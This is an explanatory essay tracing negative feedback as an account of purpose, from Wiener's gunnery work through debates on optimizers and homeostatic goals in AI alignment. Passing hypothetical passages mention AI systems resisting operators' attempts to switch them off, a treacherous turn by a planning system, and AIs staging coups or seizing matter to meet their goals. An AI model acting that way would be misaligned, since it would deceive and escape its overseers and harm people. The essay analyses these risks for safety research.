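# Negative feedback as a model of goal-seeking, and its use in AI alignment

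## How negative feedback became an account of purpose, 1943 to 1948

Negative feedback controls a system using its error, the difference between the state a sensor measures and a target state. In the standard example, a household thermostat, someone sets the target (also called the set point) to 20 degrees. The sensor reads 17, so the room is 3 degrees too cold. The thermostat opens the gas valve, and the furnace heats the house until the error is gone and the valve closes. Then heat leaks out through the walls, the reading falls, and the cycle starts again. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* treats that heat loss as a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the system away from its target. The thermostat needs no information about the weather or the thickness of the walls, because it responds to the error, whatever the cause.

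Bodies contain similar loops. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) describe how the pancreas releases insulin when blood glucose rises and glucagon when it falls, which holds the concentration near 90 milligrams per 100 milliliters. In positive feedback, by contrast, a deviation produces more deviation in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl.

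In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, together with a physiologist and an engineer, proposed negative feedback as a scientific account of purpose. Wiener went on to build the field of cybernetics around it. People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as humans intend, still use the idea, both as a design for machines and as a description of how humans might keep correcting them.

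### From gunnery to picking up a pencil

The proposal came out of war work on anti-aircraft fire. By 1940 aircraft had become so fast relative to shells that a gunner had to aim where the plane was going to be. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) puts a shell's time of flight at up to 20 seconds. Because pilots under fire swerve, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to predict the plane's curved path from its recent movements instead of extending its course in a straight line. *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948) explains why the path was partly predictable. Too sharp a turn would knock the pilot unconscious or break up the plane, the control surfaces take time to act, and a man in combat tends to fall back on his training.

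The predictor never became a working weapon. Galison, a historian of science, says that Wiener could not get it to predict more than a couple of seconds ahead. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success. Wiener described the outcome more gently, saying that the conditions of anti-aircraft fire did not justify special apparatus for predicting curved flight paths, but that the government used the mathematics for smoothing data.

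The lasting result of the work on the predictor was a by-product, an account of human movement. The gunner and the pilot were both parts of the system that the predictor had to describe, so Wiener and Bigelow needed to treat human steering in the same terms as machinery. They concluded that feedback was an extremely important factor in voluntary movement. Someone picking up a pencil wills that act, not the contraction of particular muscles, which few people could name. The movement then proceeds so that the amount by which the pencil is not yet picked up shrinks at each stage.

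If that is right, human movement should fail in the same ways as engineers' control systems. Engineers already knew that if the feedback in a ship's steering engine is too abrupt, the rudder overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, until the mechanism oscillates wildly. They called this hunting. Wiener and Bigelow asked Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist at Harvard Medical School, whether any patients do this when they reach for something. Rosenblueth answered at once that some do. The condition is called purpose tremor, and it often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. Wiener considered the answer "a most significant confirmation". It is good evidence that an error-correcting loop guides the hand, but much weaker evidence for the larger claim the three were about to make, that having a purpose consists in running such a loop.

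### The 1943 classification

In the seven-page essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to classify behavior from the outside. They considered only what an object does to its surroundings and how outside events modify the object. They deliberately left out its internal structure, which is why one scheme can cover both torpedoes and cats. They defined behavior as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. That definition covers nearly everything, so they narrowed it by successive divisions.

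The classification first separates active behavior from passive behavior. An active object supplies the energy of its own output. A thrown object is passive because all the energy of its flight came from the throw, and a soaring bird is passive because it uses energy that stays in the air around it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides active behavior into purposeful and random. Behavior is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that relying on interpretation makes the definition vague, but argued that purpose in voluntary action is a physiological fact. Someone who decides to drink selects the purpose, and the muscles follow. Some machines are purposeful by this definition and others are not. A roulette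 wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock is orderly and was designed for a purpose, but its movement does not tend toward any final condition. The movement of a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does, because seeking the target is part of how the torpedo works. Engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for machines of this kind.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" further divides purposeful behavior according to whether signals from the goal modify the behavior while it is under way. They probably do not when a snake strikes at a frog, because the strike is so fast that nerve impulses would hardly have time to travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles. The paper also distinguishes negative feedback from positive feedback, because engineers applied the word "feedback" to amplifiers that return part of their output to the input with the same sign. This positive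 feedback adds to the input signal instead of correcting it.

Continuous feedback works better than a single launch when the goal moves, but it can fail by overcorrecting. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that chases a moving light. If it overshoots badly, the light turns it back more strongly, it overshoots the other way, and the swings grow until it misses the light altogether. They compared this machine to a patient with cerebellar disease who has to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth. He shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but his hand swings wider as the glass approaches his mouth, and the water spills. This similarity led them to suggest that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

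The last division is between behavior that predicts and behavior that does not. An amoeba only follows the source it reacts to. A control engineer would now call it a reactive controller, a system that acts only on its present error. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because scent gives it information about space but not time. A cat runs toward the place where the mouse is going to be, which the authors called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and shooting with a bow is of higher order still. The authors guessed that rats and dogs cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this may be part of the difference between humans and other mammals. Prediction in this scheme means extrapolating a path. The scheme has no separate category for a planner, which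 predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses among them.

### Teleology without a future cause

Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a poor reputation in 1943, mainly because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one. For example, if catching the mouse explains why the cat ran, the catch seems to cause the run. Rosenblueth and colleagues kept the word but dropped the backward causation. They called behavior teleological when its error controls it, meaning the difference between the object's current state and the final state that counts as the purpose.

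That definition depends only on what is available in the present. The torpedo turns left because of the signal reaching it now, whether or not it later hits the target, and a torpedo that misses steers by its error in the same way. Teleology is therefore no longer the opposite of determinism, but of behavior that isn't controlled by error. From 1950 on, philosophers disputed whether control by error is enough for something to have a goal, but the narrower claim holds that a thing can steer toward an end without any influence from the future.

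The essay is less consistent about how much purposeful behavior depends on feedback. It says, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back," yet its own table lists a class of purposeful behavior without feedback, which includes the snake striking at a frog. The sentence after that claim requires only signals from the goal "at some time", and the snake did see the frog before it struck. But seeing the frog beforehand is different from correcting errors during the strike. Another example is harder to reconcile with the claim. A machine that is insensitive to light can be set to hit a luminous object, and although the person who set it received a signal from the goal, the machine never does.

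So either "negative feedback" covers any information about the goal that anyone had beforehand, in which case it no longer names a mechanism, or some purposeful behavior occurs without negative feedback. The second reading fits the table and the end of the essay, where "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says it has restricted "teleological" to the error-controlled cases. On that reading, the essay explained one large class of purposeful behavior, but its account of purpose in general still depended on the phrase about interpretation.

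### What *Cybernetics* added

Engineers had used negative feedback in steam-engine governors since the previous century. Pickering describes the founding move of cybernetics as generalizing this idea as far as it would go. Wiener and his colleagues named the field in 1947 after the Greek word for steersman, partly in honor of James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, since "governor" is a Latin corruption of the same word. The 1948 book joined feedback to information theory, computing and the study of the nervous system. Its main addition to the account of purpose is the fourth chapter, "Feedback and Oscillation", which explains the breakdown of feedback that the 1943 essay had only described.

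Wiener opens that chapter with two patients. The first watches his legs as he walks, kicks each one forward, and cannot stand if blindfolded. Late syphilis has damaged the part of his spinal cord that receives sensation from the limbs, so he can tell where his legs are only through his eyes and inner ear. The second sits quietly until someone offers him a cigarette. When he reaches for it, his hand swings past it, then back past it, and then oscillates violently. His sensation is intact, but his cerebellum is injured. Both men have strong muscles, and both have ataxia, an inability to organize movement. The first lacks the error signal, while the second receives it but responds out of proportion to it.

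Wiener then asks when a loop of the second sort breaks into oscillation. Write $A$ for what a motor does to its input, and let the loop subtract $\lambda$ times the output from that input. For an input $X$ the output is

$$\frac{A}{1+\lambda A}\,X .$$

This formula shows that feedback makes the system less sensitive to changes in the motor. A small fractional change in the motor alters the whole system by only $1/(1+\lambda A)$ as much, so if $\lambda A$ is 9, a motor that weakens by one percent weakens the system by a tenth of a percent. But feedback can also make the system oscillate, because the $A$ in the denominator depends on the frequency of the signal. Real motors respond late, and a lag that hardly matters for slow changes can amount to half a cycle for fast ones. At that frequency, subtracting the delayed signal has the effect of adding it, so the feedback becomes positive. If the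 signal returns around the loop at full strength or more, the oscillation sustains itself or grows.

How much feedback a system can have and stay stable depends on its lags. Wiener found that a motor with one simple lag, or two in a row, stays stable with any amount of feedback. With three, there is a limit. His book prints it as 1/8, but that is where his curve crosses the axis, and by his own criterion the limit is the reciprocal, 8. Åström and Murray also give 8 for the same system in the second edition of their textbook, *Feedback Systems* (2020). If the motor only repeats its input after a fixed delay, the limit is 1.

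In Mexico in 1946, Wiener and Rosenblueth also tested the theory on cats. They attached a thigh muscle to a lever, loaded the muscle until a tap set off a rhythmic contraction called clonus, and treated the rhythm as the oscillation, or hunting, of a badly adjusted servomechanism. From the timing of single nerve pulses through the parts of the loop, they calculated a rate of about 13.9 oscillations per second. The observed rates ranged from 7 to 30 and mostly fell between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent but added that they were still repeating the work and that the new results might refute it. Even if correct, the result concerns a spinal reflex in cats whose spinal cords the experimenters had cut. It supports the feedback theory of muscle control but has little bearing on purpose.

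The chapter closes with homeostasis, the regulation of the body's internal conditions. Wiener noted that a half-degree change in body temperature is generally a sign of illness, and that a permanent change of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life. He concluded that the body must contain the equivalent of all the thermostats and governors in an industrial plant. These feedback loops are mostly slower than the ones that move a hand. Wiener described both with the same mathematics, although homeostasis maintains a state and reaching for a cigarette brings about a new one.

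### Gain, delay and the limits of correction

A small example shows most of these effects without Wiener's machinery. Let $e(t)$ be the error at step $t$, say the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, and let a controller remove $k$ degrees for each degree of error:

$$e(t+1) = e(t) - k\,e(t).$$

The gain $k$ is the size of the correction per unit of error. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, which only switches a furnace on and off, this controller can heat or cool by any amount. The room starts 4 degrees too warm.

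| Gain | Correction based on | Error at successive steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | present error | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | smooth return |
| 1.5 | present error | 4, −2, 1, −0.5 | overshoots, then settles |
| 2.5 | present error | 4, −6, 9, −13.5 | growing oscillation |
| 1.5 | error one step earlier | 4, 4, −2, −8, −5, 7, 14.5 | growing oscillation |

With no delay, each step multiplies the error by $1-k$, where $k$ is the gain. The error dies away when that factor is between −1 and 1, so the loop is stable for gains between 0 and 2. A gain of 1 removes the whole error in one step. At a gain of 2.5, each correction is in the right direction but overshoots so far that the error grows.

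The last row has the same gain as the second and differs only in its delay, the time between an error arising and its correction taking effect. At the third entry the room is 2 degrees too cold, but the controller is still acting on the 4 degrees of excess heat from the step before, so it cools the room by another 6. The rule is now $e(t+1)=e(t)-k\,e(t-1)$. Trying solutions of the form $r^t$ gives $r^2 - r + k = 0$, and for any gain above 1/4 the two roots are complex numbers of size $\sqrt{k}$. The swings therefore shrink if $k$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. If $k$ is exactly 1, the errors repeat the cycle 4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0 forever.

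An exact limit exists for longer delays as well. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, credits it to earlier work by Levin and May and by Kuruklis, and extends it to systems of two variables. If the correction comes $d$ steps late, the loop is stable only when

$$0 < k < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}.$$

That gives a limit of 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.618 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten. A longer delay therefore requires smaller corrections for a given error. In 1960 Wiener raised a related worry about people trying to correct machines that act faster than they do.

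Under a steady disturbance, a lower gain leaves a larger lasting error. Suppose sunlight adds $w$ degrees at every step, so that $e(t+1)=e(t)-k\,e(t)+w$. The error stops changing when $k\,e$ equals $w$, which leaves a lasting error of $w/k$. With $w=1$ and a gain of 0.5, a room that starts 4 degrees too warm goes to 3, 2.5, then 2.25 degrees too warm, and settles at 2. The error persists because the controller acts only in response to error. At the target it would do nothing, and the sun would warm the room again. Delay limits how high the gain can be. With a delay of one step, $k$ has to stay below 1, so the lasting error is always more than $w$. With a delay of two steps, it is more than about $1.6w$.

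Åström and Murray show the same trade-off in the three-lag system. As the gain rises from 1 to 2 to 5, the lasting error falls from 0.5 to 0.33 to 0.17 of the requested change, but the response oscillates more. At a gain of 8 the system is unstable. The usual remedy for the lasting error is to make the controller also respond to the sum of past errors. If such a loop settles, it settles at zero error, because any remaining error would keep adding to the sum and so keep changing the action. Too strong a response to the sum brings the oscillation back.

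So far the size of the starting error has made no difference, since a gain of 0.5 halves an error of 4 and an error of 4,000 alike. Size does matter when the system moves away from its target on its own and the controller has limited strength. The control engineer Stein (2003) listed among the basic facts of the subject that loops with unstable components are "only locally stable", which means they recover only from small enough errors. He illustrated how hard such systems are to control with a stick balanced on the hand. A shorter stick falls faster, and he estimated that the difficulty rises steeply below about a foot and a half because human reactions are too slow.

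Take a system in which any deviation $x$ from the target grows by a fifth at each step unless an action $u$ opposes it:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

If the system starts at 4 and the controller applies its strongest correction, the state falls to 3.8, then 3.56, then about 3.27, and eventually returns to the target. From 6, the same correction gives 6.2, 6.44 and about 6.73. The boundary is 5, where the growth per step (a fifth of 5) equals the strongest correction. The states between −5 and 5 form the basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system returns to its target. Raising the gain does not enlarge the basin, because it does not increase the controller's maximum push. A system that starts at 6 moves farther from its target at every step, even if it measures its error perfectly and always pushes in the right direction.

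## Whether error correction is enough for a goal, from 1950 to 2026

Taylor (1950), a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the 1943 essay's definitions one by one in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. The essay counted any change relative to the surroundings as behavior, so by its definition a motionless rock behaves whenever something moves past it. The essay also defined a goal by a "correlation" with another object or event, but used that word only once and never explained it.

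The rock is a small problem, because the essay's later divisions exclude it. A bigger problem is that the essay leaves "correlation" unexplained. Everything that stops moving ends up in some relation to something, including a stone that has rolled into a ditch.

Taylor also attacked the idea that a goal is an object in the surroundings. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a thesis on purpose in biology, picks out three of his cases. Knights searched for the Holy Grail, which does not exist. A young organism develops toward an adult form that does not exist yet. A torpedo seems to aim at the destruction of a ship, which is an event, and not at the ship itself. Taylor also doubted that anyone could say what a machine's goal is without referring to its users' purposes.

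### The car and the compass

The October issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950) printed Taylor's criticism together with a reply and his rejoinder. The reply was by Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, who complained that there seemed to be hardly anything in their paper he did not object to. They asked the reader to imagine a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. Either a human being drives it, or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it. What important difference, they asked, does that make to the analysis of the car's behavior? (The passage later became an epigraph to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback control.)

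This answers the charge of smuggled human purposes fairly well. If the man dodges and the car turns after him every time, he learns that it is steering toward him without knowing who or what is driving. He still doesn't know whose purpose the car serves. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose critique of cybernetics Nahas discusses at length, considered a similar case in which a servomechanism replaces a pilot. Jonas held that a pilot's corrections are only the means to some further end. A pilot who merely follows orders does resemble a servomechanism, but then the purpose is the commander's, which still needs explaining. For Jonas the regress stops at living things, because they have to keep working in order to go on existing, while a thermostat's existence doesn't depend on whether it heats the house.

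Jonas and the cyberneticians can both be right. The car argument is about predicting behavior, which the man on the road can do without a theory of whose goal it is. Jonas asked what makes a goal belong to something, which error correction alone does not explain.

In 1943 Rosenblueth and Wiener held that only active objects could behave purposefully, but in 1950 they also included some passive ones, such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. It is hard to see how they could then exclude the stone in the ditch, since the stone and the needle both return to their original positions after a small push. Seventy years later, alignment researchers discussed the same case, using the example of a ball in a valley.

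In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some difficulties and gave his own account, in which behavior is purposeful when an agent desires something and believes that the behavior will bring it about. He used "belief" loosely, so that a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold, even if he never thought about the chair. This account helps explain the search for the Grail, since a knight can desire and believe in a thing that does not exist. The car and compass examples do not involve a nonexistent goal, because the man on the road and the earth's magnetic field both exist.

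### Missing goals and surplus goals

In 1959 another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, raised the problem of the missing goal with a more ordinary example. A cat crouches in front of an empty mouse hole, plainly waiting for a mouse. The 1943 text requires signals from the goal at some time to direct the behavior, but there is no mouse to send any. Saying that the cat once smelled a mouse there would not solve the problem, because the cat would wait in the same way if the smell had come from something else.

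Scheffler's other difficulty is that one piece of behavior can fit several goals at once. A torpedo that closes in on a ship also closes in on the ship's engine and cook, and it reaches a definite relation to all of them at the same moment. The 1943 text partly answers this by tying the goal to the signals that control the error. If the torpedo homes on propeller noise, the cook is ruled out as its goal. The ship and the noise both remain possible, and to separate them someone has to intervene, for example by towing a noisemaker well behind the ship and watching which one the torpedo follows. The same problem arises with the 1950 car, which follows the man's hat as faithfully as the man. Only the stipulation that the car's purpose is clear rules out the hat.

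Control engineering suggests an answer to the problem of the missing mouse. A thermostat's target is a setting inside the device, so nothing in a cold house needs to be at 20 degrees. If a goal is a stored target, neither a mouse that never comes nor an adult form that does not exist yet is much of a puzzle. But this answer abandons the 1943 method of judging goals from the outside. It also does little to explain the knights' search for the Grail. They have a description of the Grail but no instrument that shows how far away it is, so they have no error to reduce and must plan a search.

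### Search as the test of an optimizer

Alignment researchers came to the question through machine learning. Developers train a neural network by adjusting it until its outputs score well, but the finished network might pursue something other than what they scored. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. This definition explicitly depends on the system's internal structure, not on its inputs and outputs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, although people optimized it.

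Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, agreed that the test should exclude bottle caps but objected that it also excludes much more powerful things, such as plants. He split optimization into two kinds, selection and control. A selection process can try any of the options, gets a score for each one it tries, and outputs one at the end. For example, simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, builds a candidate, scores it, and tries again. A bad candidate wastes only the time spent on it and does not make later candidates worse.

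A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It makes only one flight, each turn changes which turns are possible afterward, and it gets no information about how other flights would have gone. This makes its power as an optimizer hard to measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. For a search algorithm, the space is given, and anyone can compare the output with a random pick. For the missile, someone has to decide which other flights were possible and what counts as the behavior of an unguided missile.

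Between the bottle cap and a chess program Demski placed several controllers that do no search:

- A thermostat represents its target explicitly, but similar systems need not. The flush toilet in *The Engineering of Purpose* shows how: the water level at which the valve closes depends on where the float sits on its link, and no part of the tank compares two numbers.
- A plant is something like a very complex thermostat. It achieves complicated results in complicated surroundings, with no target that anyone can point to.
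- A homing missile can carry a simple model of where its target is, yet probably steers by fixed formulas. (Demski was not sure about real missiles.) If so, it has a model and an objective but still fails the 2019 test.

A chess program is a search process, because it considers many moves and scores each one. It is also a controller, because it plays one game against a real opponent and cannot take a move back. One kind of optimization can therefore contain the other, and Demski described several ways this happens. When a controller uses search, the search is only as good as the program's model of the game or the world, but the controller's success depends on what actually happens. A program may therefore choose very well among the outcomes it models and still control badly. Search can also produce a controller, as when engineers train a robot's network in a physics simulation or when evolution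 shapes an animal. A good search algorithm also involves some control, because when each test takes a long time, the algorithm has to choose the next test well and cannot get the time back.

Demski tried and failed to define the difference between selection and control. Perfect feedback does not separate the two, because a thermostat with a flawless sensor is still a controller. He came closest with the idea that only the end result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. By that definition, someone choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts is doing control, because each pull wins or loses money as well as giving information. But Demski considers evolution a clear case of selection, and it looks more like the slot machines. He ended up suspecting that selection and control may be ways of analyzing a system more than kinds of system, and said he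 was still somewhat confused.

The distinction matters for safety even though it is unfinished. A system that plans could work out that it should behave well only until it is strong enough to misbehave. Alignment researchers call this a treacherous turn. Demski thought a powerful controller without search might also go badly wrong, but not by planning such a turn. He added that nobody understood these systems well enough to be confident about this.

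### Basins without sensors

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, returned to judging a system by its outward behavior, and included its surroundings as part of the system. A robot and the vase it moves, for example, are treated as one physical system. Flint calls such a system an optimizing system if it tends to evolve from a broad basin of attraction toward a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

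His first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly applies the rule

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \cdot 4x\,(x^2-2).$$

The last bracket is the error, the amount by which the square of the current guess exceeds 2. At the first step it is −1, so the guess rises to 1.004. Flint was interested in this program because someone can stop it partway, overwrite the guess with a different number, and still get the same answer. Most software can't recover from such a change. For example, overwriting a central variable in a running web server is likely to crash it or produce a wrong result.

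The program is an error-correcting loop like those described earlier. Near the answer, the correction is about 16 times the distance to $\sqrt2$ before it is multiplied by the step size. With a step size of 0.001, each pass removes about 1.6 percent of that distance, a gain of 0.016. A step size above 0.125 would push the gain past 2 and make the loop unstable.

Flint counted every number the computer can represent as a starting point that works, but the code he printed fails from some of them. If someone overwrites the guess with 10, the next value is 6.08 and the program recovers. With 20, it jumps to −11.84 and settles on the negative root, $-\sqrt2$. With 100, it jumps to about −3,899 and the values then grow without bound. A guess of exactly 0 never moves. The dependable basin for the positive root runs from just above 0 to a little under 16. These results show that finding a basin's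 edge takes separate work, but they don't undermine the definition, and Flint himself insisted that every basin has an edge.

A ball in a valley also counts as an optimizing system under Flint's definition. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and returns there after a push, with no sensor, no stored target and no comparison between them. Philosophers had long worried about cases like this. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau took it as obvious that a woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed and a pendulum returning to rest is not. Flint would accept the pendulum as a weak optimizing system. He treated optimization as a matter of degree and used three measures to distinguish systems like the ball from stronger ones.

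He used "robustness" to mean how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. A barrier across the slope stops the ball. If the system also includes a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier. But the robot also adds weaknesses, since a single flipped bit in its memory may disable it.

Duality is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. With the robot and the ball, the robot is clearly the part that optimizes. A tree grows toward full size, and can regrow after someone cuts it off at the base, but no part of it optimizes the rest.

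A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a new target while leaving it just as robust. Altering a few memory cells can make the robot carry the ball to the top of the hill, but no change that small will make the ball go there without the robot. Giving a tree differently shaped leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells.

Bottle caps fail Flint's test for a different reason from the one Hubinger and colleagues gave. The water ends up in the bottle only if it is already there, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set.

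### Goals as models of the wanted world

A target set divides states into those that meet the goal and those that don't, which suits finding a square root better than building a cathedral. In the February essay *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) proposed treating an intelligent agent's goal as a model of the world as the agent wants it, of the same type as its model of the world as it is. He took the idea from predictive processing, a theory of the brain that treats both beliefs and goals as models that generate predictions. If both are models, we can ask how far apart they are and whether the agent is getting closer to its goal. A utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, doesn't define such a distance.

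This is again the stored target that would have helped Scheffler's cat, but with a rich description in place of a single setting. Ngo conceded that it might be very hard to score how far a given cathedral falls short of the architect's ideal, which is the knights' problem again. But an architect who can tell whether a change is an improvement may be able to steer without a score, just as an ordinary thermostat uses only the sign of its error. This works only if the cathedral is already near enough to the ideal for such comparisons to be meaningful.

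Ngo made that limit part of the theory. In his example, a chief executive can keep a company on course by constant adjustment, but a high school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer toward it, and first has to choose among plans. He connected this with Demski's distinction between selection and control, making selection the outer loop and control the inner one. He then suggested a further loop around both, in which people choose plans that preserve their picture of who they are. A reader objected that the student's choice is already control in Demski's sense, since the student gets only one career. The objection seems right, and it shows how easily "choosing a plan" can be used to mean both imagining several careers and living one.

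Another reader pointed to decision transformers as a small working example. These networks are trained to predict recorded play, for instance in Atari games. The user specifies an outcome, such as winning, and the network produces the actions it predicts for a game that ended that way. It plays decently without a utility function, but it does not reliably pick the action most likely to bring about the outcome, because actions that usually accompany winning need not cause it. A model of the desired outcome is therefore not enough to pursue it well. Ngo called his idea "fairly inchoate" and noted that he did not know exactly what a world-model is either.

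### Five systems and three criteria

The table shows the results of the three tests on the same systems. The 1943 test is for the narrower, teleological class. In the 2020 test, the system includes the surroundings, such as the house around the thermostat.

| System | 1943: its error controls it | 2019: it searches internally for a high score | 2020: it reaches a small target set from a broad basin |
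|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Ball in a valley | No | No | Yes, weakly |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Homing missile | Yes | No, if it steers by formula | Yes, while the target stays in range |
| Chess program | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, against weaker opponents |

The chess program is the doubtful entry and the most informative one. It responds to every move its opponent makes, which looks like feedback. But it will give up its queen to win several moves later, accepting a worse position by any simple count of the pieces. A reactive controller working from that count would never do this.

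The 1943 criterion is the most useful of the three for predicting how a system breaks down. If an error signal steers a missile, we can expect the missile to lose its target if something blinds the sensor, to follow a decoy that gives the same signal as the target, and to swing from side to side if its corrections come late. We could not predict these failures just from knowing that the missile has a basin of attraction.

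The 2019 criterion helps with situations that neither the designers nor the training covered. A system that searches can find a move nobody has played before, and reversing its objective would make it good at losing. The criterion is difficult to apply to a trained network because a researcher has to find any search among the learned weights, whereas a chess programmer can read it in the code.

Flint's criterion predicts which kinds of disturbance a system will undo. Disturbances include interference by the system's operators, such as an attempt to switch it off. An observer can apply the criterion without access to the system's internals but has to try the disturbances, and the results for one kind may not carry over to another. For example, the ball with the robot and the ball without it respond the same way to every push, and an observer can distinguish them only by putting a barrier on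 the slope.

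## Set points instead of maximization: the debate since 2025

A thermostat set to 20 degrees stops heating once the room reaches that temperature, but a maximizer, a system that seeks as much as possible of some quantity, has no level at which it stops. The usual example in AI safety is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips because its goal always counts more paperclips as better. The alternative is to give an AI system targets to hold, as a body holds its temperature, so that it stops when it meets them.

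### Several needs, each with a limit

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, had written about this idea since 2017. In January 2025 he gathered the case for it in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. For a living thing, he argued, too much food is harmful in itself, and eating double does not make up for having nothing to drink. An AI should therefore have several objectives, each with its own target, and a reward that falls as the state moves away from any of them:

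$$\text{Reward} = -\sum_i w_i\,(\text{target}_i-\text{actual}_i)^2 .$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much objective $i$ matters. The highest possible reward is zero, and the system gets it by meeting every target.

Squaring the errors balances the objectives. With two equally weighted objectives, missing both by 5 gives a total penalty of 25 + 25 = 50, while meeting one and missing the other by 10 gives 100. Without squaring, both totals would be 10. Squaring also directs effort to the objective with the largest error, since reducing an error from 10 to 9 lowers the penalty by 19, while reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1.

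Pihlakas expected such a system to be safer than a maximizer. With a target of 100 paperclips, it would make about 100 and then go idle, provided its other targets were also met. It could not put all its effort into one objective without moving the others away from their targets. And because its design would allow for changing targets, it would have little reason to resist people who interrupted it or gave it new ones.

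The formula limits only the system's gains, so its losses can grow without bound. If one target is out of reach and its error stays near 100, each unit of progress toward it is worth about 199, and the other objectives hardly count. Pihlakas saw this problem and wrote that designers would sometimes have to abandon a target. Most important for the dispute that followed, he also granted that an AI might spend enormous resources on verifying its own safety unless the returns to checking diminished, and that money and guarantees against future risks have no natural level of "enough".

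### Minimizers at rest

A bolder version came in April 2025 from the science blog Slime Mold Time Mold. Its series *The Mind in the Wheel* explains psychology through feedback loops, and the eighth part is about AI. The bloggers call humans and all other animals "cybernetic minimizers" because they track many errors, such as hunger and cold, and act to bring each one to zero. Someone on a beach in Tahiti, with a drink in hand and the air at the perfect temperature, is mostly content to lie there. No amount of reward makes a reward maximizer content in this way. The bloggers therefore advise against building anything with a reward function. Taken literally, this advice would rule out Pihlakas's formula.

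Slime Mold Time Mold concedes that if the US Postal Service built an AI to minimize the delivery time of packages, the AI might stage a coup to stop anyone from sending them. Slime Mold Time Mold expects that this AI would then go to sleep, whereas an AI with a reward for every delivery would probably end up destroying all life on earth. A reader objected under the post that the first AI could also seize as much matter as possible to make sure that nobody ever sent a package again.

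The bloggers also warn against targets for growth rates. A greenhouse AI that has to double the number of plants every week, starting from one plant, needs about $4.5\times10^{15}$ plants after 52 weeks. By week 49 there would be more than one for every square meter of the earth's surface, oceans included. Negative feedback would have kept the growth rate exactly on target every week, but a constant doubling rate makes the number of plants grow exponentially.

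Slime Mold Time Mold extends this warning to controlling any rate of change, which is too broad. Cruise control, which the bloggers cite as a control system that works fine, holds a car's speed, which is the rate of change of its position. A car doesn't need a bigger engine to keep going at the same speed, whereas every doubling of the plants takes twice as much land.

They also describe reward maximizers as positive feedback loops, like a nuclear explosion. As a general claim this is wrong. The quantity $6x-x^2$ is largest at $x=3$, and a program can find that maximum with the rule

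$$x \leftarrow x + 0.25\,(6-2x).$$

A program that starts at 0 and halves its distance from a peak at 3 with each step moves to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, so it maximizes by negative feedback. Flint's square-root program can likewise count as maximizing the negative of a squared error. Pursuing a quantity that has no peak doesn't have to involve positive feedback either. A machine that adds one paperclip a minute forever is not in a positive feedback loop, which starts only when gains increase the capacity for further gains, as when a company spends its profits on more factories. An AI that maximizes money would have good reason to start such a loop, but so would an AI with a target of exactly a billion dollars, until it reached the target.

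### Byrnes's reply

Later in 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies motivation in the brain, reviewed the whole series. He agreed that feedback control is real and important in the brain, but did not agree that it offers a safe way to build powerful AI.

He began with the word "minimizer", pointing out that maximizing $X$ is the same as minimizing $-X$, or $1/X$ if $X$ is positive. The bloggers could answer that they meant minimizing an error that cannot go below zero. That would exclude $-X$ but not $1/X$. If $X$ is the number of paperclips, an AI minimizing $1/X$ would behave exactly like the paperclip maximizer, because no finite number of paperclips brings $1/X$ to zero. A floor at zero therefore helps only if the system can reach it.

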